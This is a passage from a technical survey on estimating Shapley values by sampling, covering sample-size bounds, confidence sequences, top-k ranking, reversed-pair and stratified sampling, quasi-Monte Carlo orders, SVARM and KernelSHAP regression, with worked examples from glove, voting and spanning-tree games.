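A failure probability of 5% for each player isn't 5% for the whole list. With 100 players, five estimates would miss the tolerance on average. The usual remedy is to allow each player a failure probability of δ/n. The chance that at least one estimate misses is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is δ. This holds even though all the estimates come from the same orders, so one can still use every order for every player. Hoeffding's rule becomes

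m ≥ R² ln(2n/δ)/(2ε²)

where R is the largest range of any player. Covering all three glove traders takes 958 orders instead of 738. The number of players enters only through a logarithm, so 100 players with the same range need 1,659 orders and 10,000 players need 2,580. The cost of each order, however, still grows in proportion to n.

Under Chebyshev's rule, the sum of all the players' variances replaces σ². In the glove game these variances add up to 1/2, and the rule requires 4,000 orders.

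### Relative accuracy

An absolute tolerance of 0.05 is small for A, whose value is 2/3, but too large to be useful for a voter whose value is 0.01. If every estimate has to be within 10% of the true value, ε is φ/10, and the number of orders needed depends on σ/φ. The next table applies this tolerance to one player in each of four test games, again with δ = 0.05.

| Game (100 players) | Shapley value | Normal approximation | Chebyshev | Hoeffding |
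|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 100 | 130 | 670 | 720 |
| Shoes | 0.5 | 380 | 2,000 | 740 |
| Equal vote | 0.01 | 38,000 | 198,000 | 1.84 million |
| Spanning tree | 2 | 630,000 | 3.3 million | 1.84 million |

The 630,000 orders for the spanning-tree game require 99 new evaluations each, or 62 million in total, which would take nearly two years at one per second. Hoeffding's count is the same in the last two rows because the range is 100 times the value in both.

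If no marginal contribution is negative, a given relative accuracy takes fewer orders than Hoeffding's rule suggests. *Game-Theoretically Secure Distributed Protocols for Fair Allocation in Coalitional Games* (Chan, Kuang and Xue, 2024) uses the ratio Γ of a player's largest marginal contribution to its Shapley value. The number of orders needed for a given relative error grows in proportion to Γ, whereas Hoeffding's count grows with Γ². If U is the player's largest contribution, every contribution X lies between 0 and U, so X² is at most UX. The variance σ² is therefore at most Uφ, and σ²/φ² is at most U/φ, which is Γ. In the equal vote, Γ is 100 and σ²/φ² is 99, and Chernoff's inequality guarantees the accuracy with about 111,000 orders, compared with 1.84 million for Hoeffding's.

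The argument doesn't apply to the spanning-tree game, where contributions run from −99 to 101. Matsui and Jimbo (2026), in *Approximating the Shapley Value of Minimum Cost Spanning Tree Games*, obtain relative accuracy by first converting costs into savings, the amount a coalition's members save by connecting together rather than separately. In the ring of 100 users, each would pay 101 alone and has a cost share of 2, so each user's share of the saving is 99. Estimating that share to within 10% takes only about 260 orders. But 10% of 99 is an error of 9.9, almost five times the cost share, so the conversion doesn't help anyone who has to bill users for their cost shares.

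No fixed number of orders guarantees relative accuracy in every game, because a player's whole value can come from a single coalition, as in the 20-player example in the first section. For similar reasons, *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) concludes that relative accuracy for every player is an unreasonable goal in general.

Relative accuracy is also harder to achieve in larger games. In the data-valuation model of Tamine and colleagues, a fixed owner's value shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n. If σ stays the same, the relative error falls only if m grows faster than (n/log n)². Between 100 and 10,000 owners, (n/log n)² increases by a factor of 2,500, and each order is also 100 times longer.

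In their experiments with up to 3,500 owners, however, the error fell faster than their worst-case reference curve. Most coalitions that an owner joins are large, and a new dataset changes a large pool only slightly, so σ also falls as n grows. In their model, an owner's contribution to a coalition of k others is roughly proportional to 1/k. Averaging the squared contribution over all positions gives a variance proportional to 1/n. The number of orders then needs to grow only like n/(log n)², a factor of 25 instead of 2,500. This estimate requires the worth to be a smooth function of the pooled data, which may not be true of a model with a complicated training procedure.

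### Stopping by looking

The counts so far assume one fixes m before drawing the first order. People often stop when the estimates look good enough instead, which can make an ordinary confidence interval badly wrong.

Suppose someone samples the glove game until the estimated 95% interval for A's value extends at most 0.05 on either side of the estimate. After two orders, A's two contributions are equal in five runs out of nine. The estimated standard error is then zero, so sampling stops with an estimate of 0 or 1. A minimum number of orders helps with A but is less reliable in games like the equal vote, where the first hundred contributions may all be zero.

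Another common habit is to stop sampling as soon as the intervals support a conclusion. A 95% interval checked once has a 5% chance of missing the true value. The chance that at least one interval misses rises to about 14% with five evenly spaced checks, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred, and it approaches certainty as the number of checks grows. B and C have the same Shapley value, but someone who checks the interval for their difference after every order and stops when it excludes zero will almost surely conclude eventually that they differ.

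If the looks are planned in advance, dividing δ among them is enough. For ten looks at A's estimate, this raises Hoeffding's count from 738 to 1,199. For unlimited looks, statisticians use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each m, that all contain the true value simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee holds whatever the reason for stopping, even if a participant who can see the estimates chooses when sampling ends. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) applies the method to evaluating game-playing agents and stops at the first m whose interval extends at most ε on either side of the estimate.

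Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, construct such sequences by extending the proof of Hoeffding's inequality. For a fixed λ, consider the running quantity

M = exp(λ × the sum of (X − φ) over the orders so far − mλ²R²/8)

It starts at 1, and its expected value after one more order is never higher than its current value. M therefore behaves like the wealth of a gambler in a game that is fair at best. Hoeffding's proof limits the chance that M is 40 or more at one chosen m. Ville's inequality gives the same limit, 1 in 40, for the chance that M ever reaches 40, just as a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever having $40. Applying this on both sides gives a total failure probability of 5%, and the interval after m orders is

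estimate ± (ln(2/δ) + mλ²R²/8)/(mλ)

We choose λ to make the interval tightest at the m we expect to need. The table compares the two kinds of interval for A, with λ chosen for m = 738.

| Orders so far | Hoeffding interval, one look only | Confidence sequence, any number of looks |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | ± 0.158 | ± 0.274 |
| 369 | ± 0.071 | ± 0.075 |
| 738 | ± 0.050 | ± 0.050 |
| 1,476 | ± 0.035 | ± 0.037 |
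| 7,380 | ± 0.016 | ± 0.027 |

Being able to check the interval at any time does not widen it at the planned m, and widens it by only 6% at half or twice that number. With a fixed λ, however, the interval never gets narrower than ±0.025. Someone who doesn't know how long the run will take can reduce λ during sampling, which makes the interval a little wider at every stage but lets it keep narrowing.

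These intervals still assume the worst variance that the range allows. Empirical Bernstein bounds use the sample variance s² and add a term for the risk that s² is too low. A standard version for one planned look is

estimate ± (√(2s² ln(4/δ)/m) + 7R ln(4/δ)/(3(m − 1)))

If A's first two contributions are equal, s² is zero, but the second term is 10.2, which is too large to justify stopping. As m grows, this term shrinks much faster than the first. If s² is close to the true variance, the bound requires about 106,000 orders for 10% accuracy in the equal vote, compared with 1.84 million for Hoeffding's bound. For A, whose variance is near the maximum, it requires about 1,150 orders, so Hoeffding's bound is better because it requires only 738. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also give a version that stays valid when it is checked after every order.

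They demonstrate it on seven people who share a ride along one street, with costs of 1, 10, 40, 80, 130, 175 and 200 to reach their stops. The cost of a group is the cost of its farthest stop, as in the runway game. In a typical run, it took 1,252 orders for the intervals to show which passenger has the highest Shapley value. The two largest values are 81.8 and 56.8. Someone who knew in advance that they differ by 25 could have used Hoeffding's rule to estimate every value to within 12.5, which takes 722 orders at δ = 0.05.

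The method never draws the same order twice, which narrows the intervals. But the gain is negligible until the sample exceeds roughly the square root of the number of possible orders. That threshold is about 71 orders for seven players and 1.6 billion for 20.

### Rankings and the top k

Some users only need to know how the players rank. Bachrach and colleagues rank players by their estimates and give each interval a failure probability of δ/n. If no two intervals overlap, the whole ranking is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. They advise against the normal approximation here because its small errors in the failure probability add up over many players.

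The number of orders needed to rank players depends on the gaps between their values. In the glove game, A's contribution minus B's lies between −1 and 1 and averages 1/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, 24 orders are enough to rank A above B with probability at least 95%, and 30 are enough to rank A above both other players. Estimating all three values to within 0.05 took 958 orders. Halving a gap quadruples the number of orders needed.

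The standard error for a comparison of two players should be calculated from the difference between them in each order. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024), a study of choice experiments simulated with language models, does this with 1,000 orders in games whose players are parts of a prompt. In one example, it reports a difference of 0.17 with a standard error of 0.04. Combining the two players' separate standard errors as if they were independent can give a wrong answer because both players appear in the same orders. In the glove game, A can add 1 only when B doesn't, so their errors tend to have opposite signs. The variance of the difference is 7/12, but adding the two separate variances gives only 13/36.

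Top-k identification means finding only the k players with the highest values. *SHAP@k* (2023) accepts any group of k players whose values are all at most ε below the k-th highest, so it does not have to separate tied players. A simple method is to sample until every estimate is within ε/2 of the true value, because two players can then be ranked in the wrong order only if their values differ by at most ε. This method can use far more samples than necessary because it keeps narrowing every interval after the top k are clear. In the glove game with ε = 0.05, Hoeffding's rule requires 3,830 orders, although 30 are enough to identify A as the top player.

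*SHAP@k* instead concentrates its samples on players near the boundary of the top k. At each step it finds the player inside the current top k and the player outside it whose intervals overlap most, and samples those two again. It stops when no remaining overlap allows an error larger than ε. With a hundred features and k = 10, most of the samples go to features ranked near tenth.

A full walk produces n contributions from about n evaluations, while sampling one player's contribution on its own takes two. Sampling just the undecided players therefore saves evaluations only when they are fewer than about half of all players. Early in a run, full walks are usually better.

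Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-K Shapley Identification*, point out that estimating all the values and finding the top k players also favour different samplers. The average squared error over all players depends only on the variance of each player's estimate. The chance of choosing the right top k depends on the variance of the differences between players' estimates, which is lower when their errors are positively correlated. For example, if every estimate is too high by the same amount, the ranking is still correct. In their experiments, the methods that estimated all values most accurately were not always the best at finding the top k.

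### Limits on any method

All the rules above require a number of orders proportional to 1/ε² when σ and R are fixed. Lower bounds limit how far a better method could improve on this. Bachrach and colleagues prove two such bounds for the Banzhaf index, which is related to the Shapley value but gives every coalition equal weight when averaging a player's contributions.

Their first bound concerns deterministic methods, which make no random choices. Suppose a voter faces 20 others and adds 1 either to no coalition or to half of the 184,756 coalitions with ten members. The voter's Banzhaf index is 0 in the first case and 0.088 in the second. A deterministic method could check 92,377 of those coalitions, find a contribution of zero every time, and still not distinguish the two cases. In the second case, a random sample of 33 coalitions has a 95% probability of including one to which the voter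 contributes. In general, a deterministic method needs exponentially many evaluations for an accuracy that random sampling reaches with a polynomial number.

The second bound applies to random methods too. If the coalitions to which a player contributes are few and hidden at random, any method needs at least on the order of 1/(ε√n) evaluations to find them. No method can therefore reach an exponentially small error in every game with a polynomial number of evaluations. Bachrach and colleagues call their sampler close to optimal in this sense, but 1/(ε√n) is far smaller than 1/ε². For ε = 0.001 and 100 players, the two are 100 and one million.

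The gap is similar for relative accuracy. Chan and colleagues cite a bound by Liben-Nowell and colleagues showing that for supermodular games, where players add more to larger coalitions, any randomized method needs at least on the order of 1/(nε) evaluations, where ε is now the relative error. Neither bound rules out a method that needs far fewer evaluations than sampling independent random orders.

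## Choosing orders so that errors cancel

The sample sizes in the previous section assume independent orders. But the estimate stays unbiased even if the orders depend on one another, as long as each one, taken alone, is uniformly random. If a player's marginal contribution is above its Shapley value in one order and below it in the next, the two errors at least partly cancel in the average.

### Reversed pairs

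The simplest method is to draw a random order and walk along it, then along its reverse. A player who joins early in one order joins late in the other. If a player's contributions tend to grow or shrink as the coalition gets larger, a high contribution in one order usually goes with a low one in the other.

Let X be the player's contribution in the first order and Y the contribution in its reverse. Both have variance σ². If their correlation is ρ, their covariance is ρσ², and the variance of the pair's average is (σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²)/4, or σ²(1 + ρ)/2. A sample of m orders contains m/2 independent pairs, so

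variance of the estimate = σ²(1 + ρ)/m

This is the variance for independent orders multiplied by (1 + ρ), so the number of orders needed for a given accuracy changes by the same factor. The glove game has three equally likely pairs.

| Pair of orders | A's average | B's average | C's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and C, B, A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A, C, B and B, C, A | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B, A, C and C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

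In a third of pairs, A adds 1 in both orders, so the covariance is 1/3 − (2/3)² = −1/9. Dividing by A's variance of 2/9 gives a correlation of ρ = −1/2. B never adds 1 in both orders, so its covariance is −1/36 and ρ = −1/5. Pairing therefore halves the number of orders needed for A but reduces it by only a fifth for B.

The gain is much larger in the spanning-tree game. A user who adds 101 to the cost in one order usually lowers it by 99 in the reverse order. Illés and Kerényi calculate a correlation of about −0.985, so pairing needs 1.5% as many orders. For 10% accuracy, that reduces the number of orders from 630,000 to about 9,400.

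*Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (Jansma, 2026) tested pairing each order with its reverse on a simplified climate model with 14 players, such as carbon dioxide, methane and volcanic activity. The worth of a set of factors is the warming above 2°C that they cause, summed over the years to 2100. All the factors together produce 141.3 degree-years. The largest error among the factors had a median of 0.253 degree-years with 10,000 independent orders and 0.039 with 10,000 orders in reversed pairs. Independent sampling would need about 42 times as many orders to match the accuracy of the reversed pairs.

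By then, however, the walks had passed through 97% of the 16,384 coalitions, so it would make sense to evaluate the rest and get exact values. Pairing was more useful in short runs. The median largest error was 0.52 degree-years with 50 orders in reversed pairs, which took 546 model runs, compared with 4.76 for 25 independent orders, or about 3.4 when scaled to 50 orders by the square-root rule.

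*Sharpening Shapley Allocation* (2025) includes reversed pairs in an algorithm for dividing a bank's measured risk among the units that create it.

### When pairing is exact and when it backfires

Pairing can do little for players whose contributions are rare. Suppose a player adds 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and let a be the probability of adding 1 in both orders of a pair. The covariance is a − p² and the variance is p(1 − p). Since a cannot be negative, the correlation is at least −p²/(p(1 − p)), so for p up to 1/2

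smallest possible ρ = −p/(1 − p)

In the equal vote among 100 voters, p is 0.01 and the smallest possible correlation is −1/99. Reversed pairs reach this limit because the 51st voter to arrive is decisive, and the 51st in the reverse order is the voter who was 50th, so nobody is decisive in both. But pairing reduces the number of orders needed by only 1%. For the player with 45 of 538 votes in the weighted vote, p is about 0.09, and no pairing could reduce the number by more than about 10%.

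Reversal can also increase the error. With 101 equal voters, the 51st voter is in the middle from either end, so the same voter is decisive in both orders, ρ is 1, and the second walk adds no information. The variance is then twice that of the same number of independent orders. The same voter is decisive in both orders in every majority vote without ties. In the weighted vote, ties at 269 votes are possible but rare, and ρ for the largest player is about +0.98. As Jansma notes, pairing reduces a player's variance exactly when the covariance is negative.

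A general explanation comes from comparing each coalition S with its complement S′, the coalition of everybody else. One can split v into two parts:

- Odd part: [v(S) − v(S′)]/2, which changes sign when S and S′ trade places.
- Even part: [v(S) + v(S′)]/2, which stays the same.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains that sampling coalitions together with their complements helps because the Shapley value depends only on the odd part. The same algebra works for an order and its reverse. Let P be the players before i and F the players after. In the reverse order, i joins F instead of P. The complement of F ∪ {i} is P, and the complement of F is P ∪ {i}. Player i's contributions to the even part in the two orders are therefore equal and opposite, so they cancel, while its contributions to the odd part are the same.

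Pairing therefore removes all the variance due to the even part, but samples the odd part only half as often as independent orders would. It gives a lower variance than independent orders when the even part accounts for more than half of σ². In a vote without ties, exactly one of S and S′ wins, so the even part is always 1/2 and contributes no variance for pairing to remove.

The shoes game is the opposite case. A left shoe adds 1 when right shoes outnumber left shoes among those already there. With 50 of each, a shoe that adds 1 in an order adds 0 in its reverse, and vice versa. Each player's average over an order and its reverse is therefore exactly 0.5, so two orders are enough, whereas independent sampling needs about 380 orders for 10% accuracy.

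The 2025 paper *Shapley Values* proves that one order and its reverse also give every player's exact value when interactions involve at most two players. The worth of a coalition is then the sum of an amount for each member and an amount for each pair of members, as in the highway game from the first section. Whichever player in a pair arrives second is credited with the pair's amount. Reversing the order switches which player that is, so each gets half on average, which is the correct share.

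An interaction among three players breaks the rule, because its amount goes to whoever arrives last. Averaged over an order and its reverse, a player at either end gets half of it and the middle player gets none, while the correct share is a third. Jansma gives an example with three factors that add 1, 2 and 3 alone, plus 1 for each pair and 1 for all three together. Factor 1's contributions have a variance of 14/9 in single orders, but these averages have a variance of only 1/18, all of it due to the three-way term.

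The theorem also applies to part of a game. If some players interact only two at a time and only with one another, one pair of orders gives their exact values, however the other players interact. In a five-player example in *Shapley Values*, one pair gave the first two players their exact values of −0.815 and −0.183. The other three players interact in a more complicated way, and the estimate for one of them was 1.48 when the exact value was 0.60.

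Error bars have to be calculated from the pair averages, because the two contributions within a pair aren't independent. The squared standard error is the sample variance of the m/2 averages divided by m/2. Treating all m contributions as independent would make the standard error about eight times too large in the spanning-tree game, and too small by a factor of 1.4 in a vote without ties.

Hoeffding's rule works the same way, with pairs in place of orders and the range of the pair averages in place of R. A's pair averages lie between 1/2 and 1, so 185 pairs, or 370 orders, give the same guarantee as 738 independent orders.

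### Stratifying by position

In a random sample of orders, a player lands in some positions too often and in others too rarely, which adds to the error. Stratified sampling removes this part of the error by drawing a fixed number of orders for each position.

Let μ_k be the player's average contribution in position k and σ_k² the variance of its contributions there. The total variance splits into two parts:

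σ² = average of (μ_k − φ)² + average of σ_k²

The first is the variance between positions and the second is the variance within them. If every position gets the same number of draws, only the second contributes to the error.

In the glove game, A always adds 0 in first position and 1 in second or third, so its variance within each position is zero and one draw per position gives its exact value. B always adds 0 in first or third position. In second position, it adds 1 if A came first and 0 if C did, which gives a variance of 1/4. Stratifying by position averages the variances of the three positions, which reduces B's variance from 5/36 to 3/36.

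B's draws in first and third position are mostly wasted, because the result there never varies. The best way to divide the draws, called Neyman allocation, is to sample each position in proportion to σ_k. The variance is then the square of the average σ_k, divided by m. For B, nearly all draws go to second position, which reduces 3/36 to 1/36.

*Compensating Demand Response Participants Via Their Shapley Values* (2014), which deals with payments to electricity customers, derives this allocation and notes that the σ_k are unknown in advance, so it learns them while sampling. *Relation-Stratified Sampling for Shapley Values Estimation in Relational Databases* (2025) also builds on such adaptive schemes.

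Castro Cantalejo and colleagues sample in two stages, a method that *Estimation of the Shapley Value of a Peer-to-Peer Energy Sharing Game* (2019) describes and adapts. The first stage estimates the variance in each position, the second uses those estimates to allocate the remaining draws, and the final estimate uses both stages. Castro Cantalejo and colleagues report that stratification gives gains of around 30% on average and more than 80% in the best case. If the first stage misses rare contributions in a position, as any short pilot run can, that position may get no further draws.

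One can also use bounds on the worths to decide in advance how many samples to draw for each coalition size. Maleki and colleagues consider games where a coalition's worth lies between two fixed multiples of its size. The possible range of a contribution to a coalition of k players then grows in proportion to k + 1. To minimize the sum of the Hoeffding error bounds, they draw samples in proportion to (k + 1)^(2/3). With 100 players, coalitions of 99 players get about 22 times as many samples as the empty coalition.

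Stratification works best when position largely determines the contribution. In the equal vote, a voter adds 1 in position 51 and 0 everywhere else, so one draw per position gives the exact value, while reversed pairs barely help. In the shoes game, position has little bearing on whether a shoe is matched, but one reversed pair gives the exact value.

Stratifying by order of arrival roughly halves the variance in the spanning-tree game. The first user to arrive always adds 101, while the 99th adds about −97 on average. Under the variance formula, position accounts for about 3,300 of the total variance of 6,570. This contradicts Illés and Kerényi, who cite the results of Castro Cantalejo and colleagues and describe the game as "totally resistant to stratification".

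However, separate draws take about twice as many evaluations per contribution as full walks, which cancels the gain for someone who wants all 100 values. The stratified method, which also uses separate draws, needs at least 2n² samples to cover every player in every position, so Mitchell and colleagues left it out of their tests with 90 and 107 features.

Rotating a random order avoids the extra computation. Repeatedly moving the last player to the front produces n orders, including the original, in which every player occupies every position once. Each order still gives a contribution for every player. In the glove game, the order A, B, C rotates to C, A, B and then to B, C, A. The average over these three orders is exactly 2/3 for A. For B, it is 1/3 in this set and 0 in the other possible set, so B's variance per order is 3/36, the same as before. In other games, the contributions within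 a set of rotations may be correlated, which can raise or lower the remaining variance.

Illés and Kerényi tried a smaller version on the weighted vote, rotating the 51 players by 17 places at a time to get sets of three orders. With about a million orders, this reduced the standard error by 10%, which is close to the largest reduction possible with sets of three when decisive orders are so rare.

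### Learned pairings

Reversal is only one way to turn an order into a partner for itself. Illés and Kerényi wrote an algorithm that searches for a better one for a given player:

1. Draw a number of trial orders and compute the player's contribution in each.
2. For every two positions, swap the players who occupy them in each trial order and compute the contribution again.
3. Match up positions, starting with the swap that gives the most negative covariance between old and new contributions.
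4. Draw fresh orders, make all the matched swaps at once to get each one's partner, and average the contributions.

The search takes a lot of computation because there are about n²/2 possible swaps. Only about a third of them change who comes before the player, so each trial order requires about n²/6 new contributions. For 100 players and 1,000 trial orders, that is about 1.67 million contributions. The search lowers the variance for a given budget only if it uses a smaller fraction of that budget than −ρ.

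Illés and Kerényi tested five combinations of budget and search length on each of eight games, repeating each test 1,000 times. The table gives the ratio of the standard error to that of independent sampling on the same budget, so a ratio below 1 is an improvement. It also lists the average correlation the search found with 9,500 trial orders and the correlation from simple reversal.

| Game | ρ from search | ρ from reversal | Best ratio | Worst ratio |
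|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote | +0.14 | about +0.98 | 0.96 | 1.95 |
| Equal vote | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.97 | 2.42 |
| Shoes | −0.83 | −1 | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| Runway costs | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.97 | 1.30 |
| Spanning tree | −0.93 | −0.985 | 0.57 | 3.19 |
| Bankruptcy | −0.56 | −0.56 | 0.70 | 1.76 |
| Square | −0.99 | −1 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Pairs | −1.00 | −1 | 0.00 | 1.41 |

The best ratios for the two votes and the runway game are so close to 1 that they may be due to chance. One of the two causes of the worst results is that the search can use up most of the budget. In the spanning-tree game, a search with 1,000 trial orders used 98% of a budget of 1.7 million contributions, leaving so few for the estimate that its standard error was 3.19 times that of independent sampling. With a budget of 4 million, the same search cut the standard error by 43%.

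The other cause is a search that is too short. About 60% of the time, a given voter is not decisive in any of 50 trial orders of the equal vote. The search then has no data for choosing a pairing and pairs each order with itself, which doubles the variance. The measured ratio for that search length was 1.43 on a budget of 2 million, close to the square root of 2.

In seven of the eight games, reversal does at least as well as the search and doesn't have to be learned. In the spanning-tree game, the search gradually converged on reversal. The learned rule also helps with only one player, while a reversed walk helps with all of them. A search therefore makes sense mainly for a single important player when reversal has failed. Reversal failed in only one of these games, the weighted vote, and no pairing can help much there.

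### Well-spaced orders

A random order sometimes closely resembles an earlier one and so adds little information. Mitchell and colleagues adapted quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread sample points evenly, to choose orders.

Kernel herding needs a measure of how similar two orders are. Mitchell and colleagues use exp(−4f), where f is the fraction of player pairs that the two orders rank differently. Identical orders have a similarity of 1, and an order and its reverse have a similarity of 0.018. The algorithm builds the sample one order at a time. At each step it draws 25 random candidates and keeps the one with the lowest total similarity to the orders already chosen.

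In theory, the error then shrinks in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m. But each new order must be compared with all the earlier ones, so choosing m orders takes time proportional to m². A related method, sequential Bayesian quadrature, also gives each order its own weight and takes time proportional to m³. Its weights add up to slightly less than 1, so the estimates no longer sum exactly to the worth of the grand coalition.

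The other two methods get orders from directions in space. Each direction has one coordinate per player, and sorting the players by their coordinates gives an order. If the direction is random, every order is equally likely, and the opposite direction gives the reverse order. Orthogonal sampling extends reversed pairs to larger sets. It picks n − 1 directions at right angles to one another and uses each with its opposite, which gives 2(n − 1) orders. Sobol sampling takes a standard sequence of points that fill a cube evenly, maps them onto a sphere, and sorts the players by each point's coordinates.

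Mitchell and colleagues used discrepancy to measure how evenly each method spreads its orders. The largest possible error for a given game is proportional to the discrepancy. The table shows the results for 1,000 orders.

| Players | Reversed pairs | Kernel herding | Orthogonal | Sobol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.013 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 50 | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| 200 | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

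With ten players, herding produces half the discrepancy that reversed pairs do. With 200 players, herding takes four minutes to choose the orders and gives almost no improvement, while orthogonal and Sobol sampling take two seconds or less.

A lower discrepancy does not guarantee a smaller error in a particular game, so Mitchell and colleagues also tested the methods on models trained on six data sets with 8 to 107 features. Among the older methods, including stratified sampling where it was feasible, reversed pairs were the most accurate every time. For boosted decision trees, where exact values were available, herding and Bayesian quadrature did well with 8 and 10 features but were less accurate than reversed pairs with 90 and 107. On all six data sets, orthogonal sampling was as accurate as reversed pairs in small samples and more accurate in larger ones. Sobol sampling was less accurate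 than reversed pairs on four of the six.

The ranking differed for an image classifier with 256 image tiles as players and 100 orders per image. Sobol sampling had the lowest estimated error on all eight images, and orthogonal sampling was not clearly better than reversed pairs. A full orthogonal set for 256 players has 510 orders, so the 100 orders used for each image were only part of a set.

Computing standard errors takes more care with all these methods. An orthogonal set counts as one independent observation, so estimating the variance requires several complete sets. For herding and Sobol sampling, one can repeat the whole run with different random starts and compare the results.

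### Choosing a method from a pilot sample

A pilot run of 50 random orders and their reverses is usually enough to choose a method. Its walks also count towards the final estimate, so little computation is wasted.

1. Check what is known about the game. In a majority vote without ties, reversal is harmful. If interactions involve at most two players, the first pair is already exact, and all 50 pairs will give the same estimates.
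2. Compute ρ for each player from the 50 pairs. When the true correlation is near zero, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.14, so a value of −0.1 is no evidence of a gain. If ρ is clearly negative for the players who matter, keep pairing. If it's clearly positive, switch to independent orders.
3. Group the contributions into about ten bands by position and compute the share of the variance that lies between bands. Chance alone produces a share of about 9%. If the share is much larger than that and pairing has failed, use rotations when all values are needed and separate draws by position when only one or two are.
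4. If pairing works and the budget allows at least ten or so sets of 2(n − 1) orders, try orthogonal sampling. With 20 players, ten sets are 380 orders. Kernel herding is worth considering with about ten players, if there are too few evaluations for an exact calculation.
5. Set the final number of orders with the reduced variance. For pairs, this means replacing σ² in the normal approximation by σ²(1 + ρ).

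If a player's contribution never varied in the pilot, ρ is undefined, and one cannot use the pilot to decide whether to pair orders for that player. If several players have the same role, as in the equal vote, one can pool their contributions to estimate ρ. Otherwise independent orders are safer, because pairing nearly doubles the variance if ρ turns out to be near 1.

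## Sampling coalitions instead of orders

A walk along an order uses each coalition's worth to estimate the Shapley values of at most two players. But that worth carries information about all n players, because each player is either in the coalition or not. Methods that sample coalitions directly use this information and can need far fewer evaluations than permutation sampling, though in some games they need far more.

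The coalition formula makes this possible, because one can split it into two averages:

φ_i = average worth of coalitions with i − average worth of coalitions without i

The weights are those of the coalition formula, and S ∪ {i} gets the same weight as S. In the glove game, the coalitions with B are B alone (weight 1/3, worth 0), A and B (1/6, worth 1), B and C (1/6, worth 0) and all three (1/3, worth 1), so their weighted average is 1/2. Of the coalitions without B, only A and C (1/3, worth 1) has a nonzero worth, so their weighted average is 1/3. The difference is B's Shapley value, 1/6. One evaluation of the coalition of A and B helps estimate the "with" averages of A and B and the "without" average of C.

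### Averaging worths with and without each player

Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2024) built the SVARM algorithm on this formula in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*. It alternates between drawing a coalition to update the "with" average of every member and drawing one to update the "without" average of every non-member.

For the "with" averages, SVARM picks a size s with probability 1/(sH_n), where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, and then a random coalition of that size. A given player belongs to the coalition with probability s/n, so the chance of picking size s and including the player is 1/(nH_n). This is the same for every size, as the Shapley value requires. Summed over the n sizes, the probability that a draw updates a given player's average is 1/H_n, or about one in five with 100 players. The draws for the "without" averages work the same way, with members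 and non-members swapped.

A warm-up takes 2n of the T evaluations, and the two kinds of draw share the rest equally, which leads to the bound

variance of the estimate ≤ 2H_n(σ₊² + σ₋²)/(T − 2n)

Here σ₊² and σ₋² are the variances of the worths with and without the player. H_n grows like log n, so the bound is of order log n/(T − n) if the worths stay within fixed limits. For permutation sampling, the variance is about nσ²/T, because each order takes about n evaluations.

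With 100 players and the same number of evaluations, SVARM's variance bound is lower than the variance of permutation sampling only if σ² is more than about a tenth of σ₊² + σ₋². Here σ² measures how much a player's contributions vary, while σ₊² and σ₋² measure how much the worths of coalitions vary. In the square game with 100 players, contributions have a standard deviation of 58 and the worths have one of about 3,000, so SVARM's bound is about 560 times the variance of permutation sampling.

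Stratified SVARM removes much of this variance by keeping separate averages for each coalition size, since coalitions of the same size tend to have similar worths. Each evaluation now updates one average for every player. In the equal vote among 100 voters, a coalition's worth depends only on its size, so the estimates are exact once every average has one observation. The algorithm's preparatory stage collects these observations with 1,141 evaluations, whereas permutation sampling needs about 3.8 million for 10% accuracy. The drawback is memory use, since the number of stored averages grows with n².

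### Fitting a regression

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017 to explain the predictions of machine-learning models, estimates all the values at once by regression. Give each player i a number x_i, and predict a coalition's worth as the sum of its members' numbers. The Shapley values are the numbers that minimize

the sum, over all coalitions S except the empty and grand ones, of w(S) × [v(S) − the sum of x_i over S]²

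subject to the condition that all the numbers add up to v(N). The weight w(S) is 1 divided by |S|(n − |S|) times the number of coalitions of that size.

In the glove game, all six coalitions have the same weight. B and C must get the same number b, by symmetry, so A gets 1 − 2b. The squared errors add up to 1 − 4b + 12b², which is smallest at b = 1/6. So B and C each get 1/6 and A gets 2/3, as before.

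KernelSHAP fits this regression to a sample of coalitions, drawn with probabilities proportional to w(S). With 100 players, about 10% of the draws are single players, another 10% are coalitions of 99, and only 0.4% are coalitions of 50. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* points out that these probabilities are heuristic and replaces them with probabilities based on leverage scores, which measure how strongly a single observation can influence a regression. The paper proves that a coalition's leverage score is 1 divided by the number of coalitions of its size. Its method, Leverage SHAP, therefore picks a size from 1 to n − 1 with equal probability and then a random coalition of that size. The regression reweights the sampled coalitions so that it still estimates the Shapley values.

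On the order of n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ) evaluations bring the regression's squared error within a factor of 1 + ε of the smallest possible, with probability 1 − δ. The accuracy of the Shapley value estimates depends on the game, because the smallest possible error is large if no sum of one number per player predicts the coalitions' worths well. *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (2025) later proved guarantees for KernelSHAP itself.

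### Subtracting a fitted model

A regression on single players misses whatever the players produce only in combination. Witter, Liu and Musco, in *Estimating Shapley Values for Explainable AI via Richer Model Approximations*, ask what happens if one fits a richer model instead. The answer uses additivity. If h is a model of the game, v is the sum of h and the remainder v − h, so

φ_i(v) = φ_i(h) + φ_i(v − h)

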